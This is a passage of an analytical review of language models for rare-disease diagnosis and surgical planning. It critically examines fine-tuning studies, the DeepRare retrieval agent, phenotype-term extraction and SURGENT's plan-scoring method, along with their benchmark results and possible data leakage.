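| Always the most frequent answer | 22.7% | 5.1 |

GPT-6 Luna was clearly better than the two Gemini models. On the recognition questions, Gemini 4 Argon scored barely higher than a baseline that always chooses the most frequent answer, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only matched that baseline. The sequence scores have the same faults as any similarity score. The study did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

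The questions were answerable. A model with only 4 billion weights that the team had fine-tuned on similar recordings scored 70.1% on the recognition questions and 78.2% on the sequences. Without the video, its scores fell to 28.2% and 32.6%.

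## What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can make a small model outperform much larger general models on cases like those it was trained on. The gain shrinks on records from other sources, and for diseases with only a handful of training cases, fine-tuning can fail to help or even make the model worse. Ready-made medical models often score below general models, probably more because they were built on older models than because of the extra training.

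### How developers fine-tune a model

The simplest method is instruction tuning. Each training example pairs a request with the answer the developers want, such as the record of the boy with weak muscles and the words "nemaline myopathy". Software measures how likely the model is to produce that answer and adjusts the weights to make it more likely. It repeats this over thousands of examples, usually several times each.

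Training on worked reasoning uses longer answers that go through the findings and weigh the alternatives before naming the disease. Doctors have little time to write these, so developers usually get a stronger model to produce them, but that model often fails on rare diseases. When it fails, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RareDxR1*, give it its wrong attempt, relevant facts and other models' answers, and ask it to correct itself.

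Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze each original grid of weights, W, and train two narrow grids, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new grid = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Here r is the width of the narrow grids and α is a fixed scaling number. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million weights. With r set to 8, B and A together hold 131,072 weights, or 0.2% as many.

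### Diseases with few training cases

A model fine-tuned on only two patients with a disease may learn features they happened to share, such as a heart murmur or one doctor's way of writing notes. This overfitting lowers accuracy on other patients. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but the resulting model can still lose abilities.

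Duque, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification*, tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, on the primary care notes of 1,900 children in Madrid. The model had to choose one of 19 rare diseases or "none" for each child. They then fine-tuned the same model with LoRA on most of the children's notes and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until they had tested every child once. The share of correct answers rose from 38.5% to 67.9%. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

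| Correct label | Children | Right, zero-shot | Right, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital hypothyroidism | 305 | 93 | 213 |
| Craniosynostosis (skull bones that fuse too early) | 265 | 155 | 163 |
| Renal dysplasia (malformed kidneys) | 233 | 113 | 113 |
| Tetralogy of Fallot (a heart defect) | 179 | 69 | 134 |
| Seven diseases with 28 to 55 children each | 244 | 81 | 112 |
| Turner syndrome | 22 | 11 | 5 |
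| Angelman syndrome | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| Six other diseases with 23 children or fewer each | 42 | 4 | 6 |
| None of the 19 | 593 | 198 | 540 |

For the eight diseases with 23 children or fewer each, correct answers fell from 23 to 15 out of 81 after fine-tuning. The untuned model had assigned rare labels often. For example, it labelled about 154 children as having Turner syndrome, 11 of them correctly, while the tuned model used that label about six times, five of them correctly. Fine-tuning mostly made the model answer "none" more often. That removed hundreds of false alarms, but of the 1,307 children with one of the diseases, the number labelled "none" rose from about 298 to 546.

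The study's task was also easier than diagnosis, because many of the notes name the disease. The tuned model identified the only child with scleroderma, so it can't have trained on another case of it. A keyword search with no training on the children's notes got 67.4% right, almost matching the tuned Llama.

RareDxR1 is a better test of diagnosis. Its developers tuned models with 14 billion weights on 20,901 published cases from RareArena and on questions and answers drawn from disease catalogues and medical papers. They grouped 1,025 test cases by how many training cases there were for each disease, then compared the version built on the open model Qwen3 with DeepSeek-R1, an untuned general model almost 50 times larger.

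| Training cases of the disease | Test cases | DeepSeek-R1, top-1 | RareDxR1, top-1 | DeepSeek-R1, top-10 | RareDxR1, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 19.2% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 to 18 | 544 | 41.0% | 43.4% | 56.6% | 67.5% |
| 19 or more | 429 | 51.3% | 69.2% | 65.7% | 88.3% |

On the first answer, RareDxR1 led by 18 points for diseases with many training cases but by only 2 points for those with a few. For diseases with no training cases, it got 15 first answers right against 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Its top-10 lead on these diseases was larger, so the training probably helped somewhat, perhaps because the model had probably read descriptions of them in the catalogue material.

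The team also checked whether training had weakened the model's general ability and found no loss on a benchmark of common diseases. The version of RareDxR1 built on a small DeepSeek model scored 35.7%, against 27.8% for the model it started from.

Developers can also fine-tune models on synthetic patient cases. To train their model, RaDaR, Chen, Zhou and colleagues had language models write 104,666 synthetic cases from catalogued lists of each disease's features, and added them to 49,170 published cases. In an experiment on a smaller version of the model, the synthetic cases raised accuracy by 7.3 points on diseases with no real training case. Accuracy rose slowly with the number of synthetic cases per disease, roughly in proportion to that number raised to the power 0.082, so 30 cases gave about 1.3 times the accuracy of one.

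Synthetic cases can only reproduce information already in the catalogue. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases had no training cases because nobody had recorded their features in a usable form.

### RareSeek-R1

In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (November 2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues describe RareSeek-R1, which was trained on far more hospital data. They started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, and tuned it with LoRA in two stages.

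The first stage used 149,341 texts: 48,852 hospital records of diagnosed patients, the 35,722 textbook and guideline entries described earlier, 30,101 published case reports and 34,666 synthetic cases. The textbook material covered thousands of diseases, but the hospital records covered only 263, and the patients' average age was under four.

The second stage used 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning on 157 diseases. Clinicians wrote 500 of them and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rest. GPT-4o screened the generated examples, and clinicians reviewed those that looked doubtful.

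The team put several general and medical models through the same training to measure the effect of each stage. The knowledge stage raised accuracy by an average of 11.8% on records from the hospitals that supplied the training data, 9.6% on records from other hospitals and 4.4% on the phenotype lists in RareBench. The reasoning stage added 9.5%, 7.9% and 3.9%. Both stages helped much less on phenotype lists than on hospital records.

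The table gives top-1 accuracy for the finished model before the team added any retrieval.

| Test cases | RareSeek-R1 | General model | Exomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,306 records from the training hospitals | 68.4% | 48.7% (o1) | 5.7% |
| 283 records from other hospitals | 71.9% | 57.8% (GPT-5) | 4.6% |
| 1,197 RareBench phenotype lists | 39.2% | 35.3% (GPT-5) | 23.2% |
| The 5,213 published cases from the Reese benchmark | 21.0% | not given | 27.0% |

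Exomiser scored so low on hospital records because it had to work from terms that software had extracted from translated Chinese notes. RareSeek-R1 also struggled with extracted terms. Its accuracy on the training-hospital patients fell from 68.4% to 19.2% when it was given only those terms. On the published cases, where experts had chosen the terms, Exomiser was ahead.

The test patients were new to the model. The 283 outside records came from hospitals that had not supplied training data, but these hospitals share a Tianjin data platform with some that had, so the settings were only partly new. The outside records covered only 21 diseases. Yang and colleagues did not report a separate score for diseases missing from the training data, although the RareDxR1 team did.

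The team also ran a smaller test on 147 patients from the Guangzhou children's hospital that had supplied much of the training data. These patients had 109 different diseases, and RareSeek-R1 ranked the right one first in 31.2% of cases using only their records. This was lower than its accuracy on the main internal test, but these patients had all needed exome sequencing, so they were probably harder to diagnose. The drop would also be expected if the model does best on the diseases it saw most often in training, since the main test averaged 57 patients per disease and this one fewer than two.

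The high score on the training hospitals' records has another weakness. The model named the right disease in 47.5% of cases from the chief complaint alone, which is usually a line or two on why the patient came. Few rare diseases are that easy to identify from one symptom, so some complaints may have mentioned an earlier diagnosis, or a few diseases may have been frequent enough in the records to make guessing easy.

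Yang and colleagues then connected the model to a knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, symptoms, genes and 635,439 DNA variants.

| What the model received | Top-1 without the graph | Top-1 with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou patients: record only | 31.2% | 33.2% |
| Guangzhou patients: record and shortlisted variants | 57.5% | 77.0% |
| Published cases: phenotype terms only | 21.0% | 41.4% |
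| Published cases: phenotype terms and variants | 55.0% | 73.4% |

When the model had only the patient's record, the graph added 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 147 patients. The graph helped far more when the model also had variants to look up. That gain may be inflated for the published cases, because the graph includes catalogues of published disease-causing variants, and a search could return the patient's own variant along with the disease it causes.

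The comparison with physicians used 110 patients with 12 neurological or metabolic diseases. Nine physicians, three at each level of seniority, read the records without reference sources. Two weeks later they read the same records with the output of RareSeek-R1 and its graph.

| Reader | Top-1 accuracy alone | With RareSeek-R1 and the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Junior physicians | 37.6% | 54.5% |
| Mid-level physicians | 47.9% | 59.7% |
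| Senior physicians | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| RareSeek-R1 | 47.3% | 58.2% |

The model therefore performed like a mid-level physician alone and like a senior one with the graph, at least on these 12 diseases. The physicians' improvement is harder to interpret because no group reread the records without help, and rereading alone may have improved their answers. Even with help, junior physicians scored below the model with the graph, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers.

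### Why medical models often score below general ones

Ready-made medical models have done much worse than these purpose-built ones. In the Reese benchmark, all three medical models, including Meditron, scored below all four general ones. Eiz AlDin and colleagues found that, on hospital notes, Llama 3.3 ranked the right disease first twice as often as the medical model OpenBioLLM. On the surgical exam SurgiQ, a general Qwen model beat most of the medical models. The *DxDirector* paper reports that the medical model MedFound got 24.0% of RareArena cases right, the same as GPT-4o, while OpenAI's o3-mini got 33.0%.

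Model size explains little of this. MedFound has 176 billion weights, and DxDirector's own model, 25 times smaller, scored 36.2%. OpenBioLLM and Llama 3.3 are the same size.

The age of the starting model is a better explanation. OpenBioLLM is based on Llama 3, so it lacks the improvements in the later Llama 3.3. Meditron-70B dates from 2023. Models from that period also lack the long training in step-by-step reasoning that newer general models get. In the DxDirector tests, o3-mini, which has that training, beat GPT-4o, which doesn't, by 9 points. MedFound, which has medical training, only matched GPT-4o.

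Another possible cause is that developers often train medical models to answer exam questions, where the model picks from a short list. Diagnosing a patient means naming a disease without such a list. This difference may well matter for rare diseases, but it can't explain the SurgiQ results, because a general model came first there even though the task was an exam.

Comparing a tuned model with its base model is fairest because it removes differences in age and size. RareDxR1 makes this comparison for two small open models.

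| Starting model | RareArena test, before | RareArena test, after | Hospital notes, before | Hospital notes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill 14B | 25.8% | 52.3% | 39.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.7% | 55.5% | 40.3% | 49.0% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped both models, but the RareArena test cases came from the same collection as the training cases. On American hospital notes, which the models had not trained on, the gain was only about a third as large. The tuned Qwen model still beat every untuned general model on those notes, the closest being ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro at 44.6%. An off-the-shelf medical model, Baichuan-M1 14B, scored 45.4%, so medical models don't always trail general ones.

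None of these tests included the strongest general models of late 2026, and a fine-tuned model can lose its lead when a better general model appears. Its developers can fine-tune a newer model, but they need the data and computing power each time. Fine-tuned models can also be hard to correct, because their reasoning may be spread across weights that clinicians can't easily inspect or revise (*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, 2026).

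### Predicting the next action in a gallbladder operation

*Surgical Action Planning with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared zero-shot and fine-tuned models on the same kind of task as SAP-Bench. Its 225 samples came from 50 recordings of gallbladder removal. Each sample gave the model the surgeon's last five actions and the current view, and the model had to rank its three best guesses for the next action out of five possible ones. The training samples came from 35 recordings, and the 57 test samples came from the other 15.

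LLM-SAP can use a vision-language model to plan directly from the video, or to describe the scene in words for a text-only model that does the planning. The prompt also contains the stages of the operation and its safety rules. For fine-tuning with LoRA, GPT-4o wrote 118 example answers, 63 for the text models and 55 for the vision model, and training went through them 50 times.

The team reports standard accuracy and a relaxed version, which follows the same rule as in SAP-Bench and also accepts the action after next.

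| Model | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Relaxed top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (text), zero-shot | 45.6% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (text), fine-tuned | 45.6% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (text), zero-shot | 45.6% | 59.7% | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (text), fine-tuned | 45.6% | 79.0% | 80.7% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL (vision), zero-shot | 40.4% | 57.9% | 68.4% | 72.1% |
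| Qwen2-VL (vision), fine-tuned | 47.4% | 54.4% | 68.4% | 60.5% |

Xu and colleagues highlight a 19.3-point gain for Qwen2.5-72B, but that gain is in top-2 accuracy. Both this model and the smaller text model got their first suggestion right for 26 of the 57 samples, before and after fine-tuning. Since all four scores are identical, the models probably gave the same first answers each time, perhaps by nearly always choosing the most common action. Fine-tuning improved only their second and third suggestions. Before fine-tuning, their top-3 accuracy was close to the 60% that random guessing would give.

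The vision model's first suggestion was correct 27 times, up from 23, but that change is too small to mean much, and the model's relaxed score fell.

A gain on gallbladder removal might not carry over to a harder operation. The task has five actions, and most gallbladder removals follow much the same course. A surgeon removing the head of the pancreas makes many more decisions, and the right next step often depends on how the tumour lies against a vessel. Xu and colleagues tested only gallbladder removal and leave other operations to future work.

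The earlier results on surgical video are also a reason for caution. Gao and colleagues' small tuned model scored high on recordings similar to its training material. In Rau and colleagues' tests, the trained programs did less well relative to GPT-4o on recordings from elsewhere, even when the operation was the same.

Training data will also be scarce for the operations where surgeons most want help. A hospital that performs a complex operation 20 times a year would need almost two years to collect as many recordings as Xu and colleagues used for training. That number was not enough to improve the text models' first suggestion.

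## What retrieval and tool use change

Retrieval and tools give a model information when a question arrives, whereas fine-tuning stores medical knowledge in its weights beforehand. This lets a model use a case report from last week or run Exomiser on a patient's DNA data. DeepRare, the agent system mentioned in the first section, ranked the right disease first in 57.2% of cases on average, compared with 33.4% for the best unaided model. Much of that lead comes from small test collections in which the system could look up very similar patients. On hospital patients whose disease was missing from its store of past cases, DeepRare scored about 11 percentage points above the same model alone.

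### How DeepRare works through a case

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe the system. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, runs the process and keeps its findings in a shared memory. For the boy with weak muscles, it would go through these steps:

1. **Extract phenotype terms.** The model picks the findings out of the clinic notes, and a second program matches each to the closest HPO term. It discards a finding if no term is close enough.
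2. **Search the literature.** The system queries a web search engine, PubMed and catalogues such as Orphanet, usually taking the first five results. A small model summarises each page and drops those that aren't medical.
3. **Find similar patients.** It compares the boy's terms with those of 67,795 past cases, picks the 50 closest and asks a model whether each patient probably has the same disease.
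4. **Ask other programs.** Two phenotype-matching programs each suggest diseases, and so does a language model working without tools.
5. **Propose diseases.** The main model combines all this into a first list of five.
6. **Analyse the DNA data.** If there is a file of variants, Exomiser ranks the genes, and the model revises its list.
7. **Check and repeat.** The system looks up each proposed disease, and the model judges whether it fits the patient. If it rejects all of them, the system searches more widely and starts again.
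8. **Write the answer.** The result is a ranked list with reasons and links, after a program has removed links that don't load.

The loop in step 7 is a weak safeguard against plausible wrong answers. It runs again only if the model rejects every disease, so the search ends once the model accepts a wrong one. In the checking step, the model is also prompted for evidence that supports its conclusion, but not for the strongest evidence against it.

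### Where the average comes from

The *Nature* version (2026), which has the same title, reports the headline average of 57.2% for cases described by phenotype terms alone. The runner-up was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning enabled. The 57.2% average weights seven public collections equally, although one has 40 cases and another has 2,283. The last row of the table instead weights every case equally, using the published scores.

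| Collection | Cases | DeepSeek-V3 alone, top-1 | DeepRare, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (published cases) | 40 | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| MyGene2 (shared by families and clinicians) | 146 | 20.8% | 72.6% |
| RAMEDIS (submitted by researchers) | 624 | 40.1% | 72.6% |
| LIRICAL (published cases) | 370 | 33.2% | 55.9% |
| HMS (a clinic in Hannover) | 88 | 42.0% | 57.0% |
| DDD (a gene and disease database) | 2,283 | 34.0% | 43.0% |
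| MIMIC-IV (a Boston hospital) | 1,875 | 14.6% | 29.2% |
| Average of the seven collections | | 27.1% | 57.2% |
| All cases counted equally | 5,426 | 27.5% | 43.7% |

The first three collections hold 15% of the cases but account for about 70% of the gain in the average. When every case counts equally, the gain shrinks from 30 points to 16. The largest collection is also an odd test, because its "cases" appear to be database entries that link a gene to a disease and its features, not individual patients.

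On the Boston records, DeepRare doubled the unaided score, but its first five suggestions still missed the right disease for about 61% of patients. These records were selected by billing code, so in some of them the rare disease probably had little to do with the hospital stay, as described earlier for MIMIC-RD.

The prompts also gave DeepRare a small advantage. Its instructions required every answer to be a rare disease. The unaided models were told only to act as rare disease specialists and list the five most likely diagnoses, so they could waste places on common diseases.

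GPT-4o marked the answers by reporting where the correct disease appeared in each list. Its instructions had no rule for subtypes or broader categories, so it had no set way to mark near misses. Zhao and colleagues report a separate check of its reliability. Because GPT-4o marked every system's answers, lenient marking would distort the absolute scores more than the gaps between systems.

### What each part adds

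GPT-4o alone averaged 26.1%, and the same model inside DeepRare averaged 54.7%. Zhao and colleagues switched off parts of the system to find out why. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

| Test cases | Model alone | With similar cases only | With tools and checking only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| RAMEDIS | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 73.2% |
| LIRICAL | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
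| HMS | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Shanghai patients whose disease is not in the case bank | 26.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

The first four rows use GPT-4o and the last uses DeepSeek-V3. On RAMEDIS, nearly all of the gain came from finding similar patients, while the literature search, the other programs and the checking step together added about one point. RAMEDIS has 624 patients but only 74 diseases, and Zhao and colleagues say the case bank contains patients very similar to those in RAMEDIS and MME.

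Using past cases is legitimate, since doctors do it too, but it helps most with diseases that have many past cases. The last row is closer to what a patient with one of the rarest diseases would face. In that row, the full system solved 57 of 153 cases, and the model alone solved 40.

Simpler forms of retrieval helped much less. In the same tests, a DeepSeek model with web search averaged 27.5%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 without it. Adding basic retrieval to DeepSeek-V3 raised the average to 31.3% but lowered the score on four of the seven collections. MDAgents, which has copies of a model play a panel of doctors, scored below the single model it was built on.

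### Whether the search found the patient's own report

Several of these collections come from published papers or public websites. If a system searches PubMed for an unusual combination of findings, the first result may be the report on that same patient, with the diagnosis in the title. The score would then measure how well the search engine finds documents.

Zhao and colleagues removed identical matches between the test cases and the case bank. This would miss a patient who appears in both but is described in slightly different terms, which could easily happen because the bank includes 49,685 cases from the published literature. The methods section lists the search engines and databases in detail but describes no step that keeps a patient's source report out of the search results.

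The disease catalogues could also leak answers, because DeepRare reads the kind of disease profiles that Jiang and colleagues found to overlap with published test cases.

Zhao and colleagues put recent Boston records in the test set and older ones in the case bank. Unless they also separated the patients, the bank may contain earlier admissions of patients in the test set. For the Shanghai records, they merged each patient's visits first.

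The Shanghai records from Xinhua Hospital give the cleanest estimate of the gain because they were unpublished. On 975 cases, DeepSeek-V3 got 42.4% right alone and 58.3% inside DeepRare. Part of this 16-point gain came from the case bank, which held 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital. For patients whose disease was not in the bank, the gain was 11 points. A hospital that installed such a system could reasonably expect a gain of about 11 to 16 points, not the 30 points in the headline average. To check for leakage, researchers could log every page the system opens and count how often one describes the test patient.

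The gain may also differ for newer models. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Comparison with Exomiser and with physicians

DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 69.1% of 168 Xinhua patients with exome data, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. Without the exome data, DeepRare's rate was 39.9%. At a second hospital, in Hunan, DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 63.6% of 162 patients and Exomiser for 58.0%, a difference of nine patients.

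Exomiser is one of DeepRare's own tools, so the comparison shows what a language model adds by reordering Exomiser's results. In one example, a patient had poor vision and an abnormal retina. Exomiser ranked a blood disorder first and did not include optic atrophy in its top five. DeepRare ranked optic atrophy first because the patient had a damaging variant in a gene that causes it.

Another example suggests that the comparison may be unfair to Exomiser. The patient had a kidney disorder caused by variants in the gene *SLC4A1*, and Exomiser's first suggestion was a red blood cell disorder caused by variants in the same gene. That suggestion would have led a laboratory straight to the right gene, but a marker comparing disease names would have counted it as wrong.

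Genetic testing had confirmed the diagnosis of every patient in these two groups. In ordinary care, sequencing leaves most patients without a diagnosis, so a laboratory should not expect DeepRare to solve 69% of its new cases.

The comparison with doctors used 163 Xinhua cases and five physicians with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but not AI.

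| | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRare | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Physicians (average) | 54.6% | 65.6% |

This comparison is stronger evidence than the one with a single kidney specialist in Ao and colleagues' study, and DeepRare's lead on the first answer is substantial. But the team dropped 37 of the original 200 cases because the physicians considered them too sparse to judge. DeepRare could also search thousands of the hospital's earlier records. The manuscript's text says that DeepRare and the physicians read extracted phenotype terms, but a figure caption says they read the original notes. If they read only the terms, the physicians had very little information, because the Xinhua cases average four terms each.

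BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis*, a short comment on the *Nature* paper, calls the work a conceptual advance but says its clinical impact remains to be proven. Zhao and colleagues write that hospitals have tried the system and that diagnosis became more efficient, but give no figures with that statement.

### What the references prove

Ten specialist physicians checked the references in 180 of DeepRare's answers and judged 95.4% of the references accurate, meaning reliable and relevant to the diagnosis the system had given. The *Nature* abstract describes this as agreement with the system's reasoning chains, which is a stronger claim. A reference can be reliable and relevant to a wrong diagnosis, and many must have been, since DeepRare's first answer was wrong in a large share of cases.

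Some references are also circular. In step 4, a language model without tools suggests diseases, and DeepRare can cite those suggestions as sources. In one published example, five of the 15 references cited the model's own guesses. The physicians also found invented web addresses. The program that tests links checks only whether a page exists, not whether it supports the statement.

Still, retrieval offers much more than an unaided model does. A geneticist who receives a link to an Orphanet entry can check it in a minute.

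### What DeepRare still gets wrong

Retrieval supplies missing facts, but the model still has to weigh them. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was not among DeepRare's first five suggestions. They attributed 41% of the failures to giving findings the wrong weight, 2.5% to wrong facts, and 2.5% to misuse of a retrieved source. For example, the system sometimes relied on a positive antibody test, which occurs in many conditions, and paid too little attention to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which points to far fewer. Groza and colleagues saw the same weakness in unaided models, which described diseases well but ranked them badly.

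In a further 38.5%, DeepRare had chosen a disease that looks almost identical to the correct one. One newborn had high blood ammonia, low muscle tone and swelling of the brain. DeepRare's first suggestion was ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, but the baby had a different defect in the same chemical pathway. A urine test can usually tell the two apart, but its result was not in the input and could not have been retrieved from any document.

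DeepRare is meant for cases where someone already suspects a rare disease. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding a small program, trained on about 115,000 descriptions, that first separates rare from common conditions. They tested it on 1,227 people with rare diseases and 4,825 who were healthy or had common conditions. The program found 86.5% of the rare cases, and 84.1% of the cases it flagged were rare.

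DeepSeek-V3 working alone found 91.3% of the rare cases, but only 27.0% of its alarms were right. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3,000 of the 4,825 people without a rare disease, too many for a clinic to use it for screening. This is one of the few direct measurements of how an unaided model handles ordinary patients. The trained program wrongly flagged about 200, but if 1 patient in 100 had a rare disease, only about 17% of its alarms would be right.

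### A small model with an answer sheet

Retrieval can also help a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 121 diseases in China's first official rare disease catalogue. Each test case described a disease's typical features, with its name and gene variants removed. The models gave one main diagnosis and five alternatives, and an answer counted as correct if the disease, a synonym or a broader category appeared among the six.

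| Model (English prompts) | Right |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with retrieval | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 9.9% |

These scores are far higher than in tests on patients, because textbook descriptions are easier and the marking was generous.

The small model's gain from retrieval came from a knowledge base of ChatGPT-4o's answers to the same 121 cases, so the model only had to find the matching entry and copy it. ChatGPT-4o had the right disease as its main diagnosis in 94 cases, and the small model with retrieval got 96 right. The result shows that a small model can use a good source, but the test didn't measure how well one would do with a medical catalogue and a new patient.

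Zhong and colleagues deliberately left ChatGPT-4o's mistakes in the knowledge base. Whenever the entry was wrong, the small model's answer was wrong too. In one case of glycogen storage disease, the model answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly after retrieving a correct entry.

The test of step-by-step reasoning was even narrower. The team kept the prompt the same and switched to DeepSeek-R1 7B, a version of the same small Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained to imitate its large reasoning model. It got 12 of 121 cases right. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the retraining erased medical knowledge. Whether or not they are right, the result is weak evidence about reasoning in larger models.

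In the same study, 11 clinicians also reported how many of the 121 diseases they could diagnose. The median was 15 and the range was 1 to 98. For most of them, even an imperfect lookup tool would bring up diseases they would not have considered.

### How a wrong phenotype term spreads

In DeepRare, the literature search, the case search, the matching programs and Exomiser all start from the same phenotype terms. If the extraction step assigns a finding the wrong term, every tool receives the error, and their results may then agree with one another. The main model could easily treat that agreement as confirmation.

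A missing term can do as much harm. If the extraction step had missed the thread-like rods in the boy's muscle fibres, a matching program could not have distinguished nemaline myopathy from spinal muscular atrophy.

Zhao and colleagues had physicians check extracted terms for about 367 records. When DeepSeek-V3 extracted the terms directly, 58.4% were wrong. Giving the model a list of candidate terms lowered that to 30.8%, and DeepRare's method lowered it to 13.1%. In one remaining error, the method replaced "autoinflammatory syndrome", in which the immune system causes inflammation without an infection, with "sepsis", a life-threatening response to infection. A search on "sepsis" would return the wrong literature. DeepRare reduces the effect of such errors by showing the main model the original notes before the final diagnosis, but by then it has already run the first searches.

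The most detailed study of extraction used longer and messier records. In *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system, RARE-PHENIX, with data from 2,671 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. They tested it on 16,357 notes about 143 patients at another hospital, all written before the network's specialists saw the patients. The system extracts findings, uses retrieval to match them to HPO terms, and ranks the terms by how much they would help a diagnosis. The study compared its output with the terms that the network's clinicians had chosen for each patient.

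With the best model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, the first two stages found 71% of the clinicians' terms, and 43% of the terms they produced were on the clinicians' list. For a typical patient with 17 clinician-chosen terms, that means a list of about 28, with 12 matches and 16 extras, and 5 of the clinicians' terms missing. Without the matching stage, only 25% of the terms produced were on the clinicians' list. The ranking stage then raised the share of matches among the first ten terms by 11 to 14 percentage points over a random order.

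Many of the extra terms are harmless. Clinicians leave out vague symptoms such as nausea, and the system often picked a slightly broader term than the clinicians did.

Shyr and colleagues reviewed 271 missed terms and attributed only 3% to true extraction errors. Most of the others were findings that the notes expressed indirectly, such as "both feet appear to be small" for the term "short foot". Some were physical findings that nobody had written down. A ranking program that never receives the term "short foot" is affected in the same way whatever the reason for the miss.

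The study did not measure how these errors change the final diagnosis, but the steep drop in RareSeek-R1's accuracy on extracted terms gives some idea of how large the effect could be.

### SURGENT and the scoring of surgical plans

*SURGENT* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to surgery. Its system covers care before, during and after an operation, and starts with a planner that builds several plans at once.

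The planner asks a language model for five possible first steps, scores them and keeps the best two. It extends each of those with five possible second steps, keeps the best two of the ten resulting plans, and does the same for a third step. In total it scores 25 full or partial plans. A plan can earn up to 1 point:

| Criterion | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Addresses the aim of the operation | 0.30 |
| Includes safety measures, such as control of bleeding and infection | 0.25 |
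| Puts the steps in a logical order | 0.20 |
| Is concrete and feasible | 0.15 |
| Is clear and brief | 0.10 |

Adding up points like this allows a dangerous plan to outscore a safe one. Suppose a plan for the pancreas operation is perfect except that it cuts through the pancreas before checking for spread. It could score 0 for order and still get 0.80. A safe but vaguer plan might get 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.05, for a total of 0.78. Li and colleagues' rules for stomach operations avoid this problem by rejecting any plan that puts a required step in the wrong place. SURGENT's planner also stops at three steps, so its output is an outline.

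After planning, the system assigns the case to simulated hospital departments. Each department retrieves the most relevant part of the patient's record and similar past cases, and a laboratory agent looks up abnormal test results in guidelines and the literature. Another model combines their advice, the planner checks it for conflicts and gaps, and a clinician reviews the result.

Shi and colleagues tested SURGENT on 530 records from leading hospitals. GPT-4o rated each surgical plan's feasibility, apparently out of 10, by comparing the plan with a reference.

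| System | Plan feasibility | Adherence to guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 6.32 | 69.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, zero-shot | 6.57 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek, zero-shot | 6.84 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek, with worked examples | 7.53 | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek, several step-by-step answers combined | 8.13 | 86.3% |
| SURGENT without the departments | 7.87 | 85.4% |
| SURGENT without the planner | 8.90 | 92.8% |
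| SURGENT (built on DeepSeek) | 9.33 | 95.3% |

Of the parts the team removed, the planner contributed least to these two scores. Dividing the work among departments contributed most, followed by the memory that selects relevant records. That fits the idea that unaided models struggle partly because the important facts are buried in long records.

The scores are weak evidence that the plans are safe. A language model scored feasibility with a reference plan to compare against, so a sound plan that differed from the reference may have lost marks. The hospital records also included the surgeons' planning notes, so the test is fair only if the developers kept those notes out of the memory that SURGENT searches. Five experts rated the reasoning and teamwork of the simulated departments between 4.58 and 4.70 out of 5, but they had no other system's output for comparison, and nobody tracked what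 happened to patients.

The results for safety warnings during an operation are weaker. SURGENT caught 74.5% of the risks and had a false alarm rate of 33.2%, which seems to mean that a third of its warnings were wrong. That is better than the unaided models, which had false alarm rates above 50%, but a surgeon may start to ignore the warnings if one in three is false.

### What text can say about one patient's anatomy

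SURGENT draws on written sources, including medical records, test results, guidelines and research papers. These can supply much of what a surgeon needs. A guideline can state how much contact with a vessel makes a pancreatic tumour unsuitable for immediate surgery. An old operation note may record dense scar tissue, and a radiologist's report may give the tumour's size and the vessels it touches. Written knowledge about the order of steps in an operation also helps, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests of models on surgical video.

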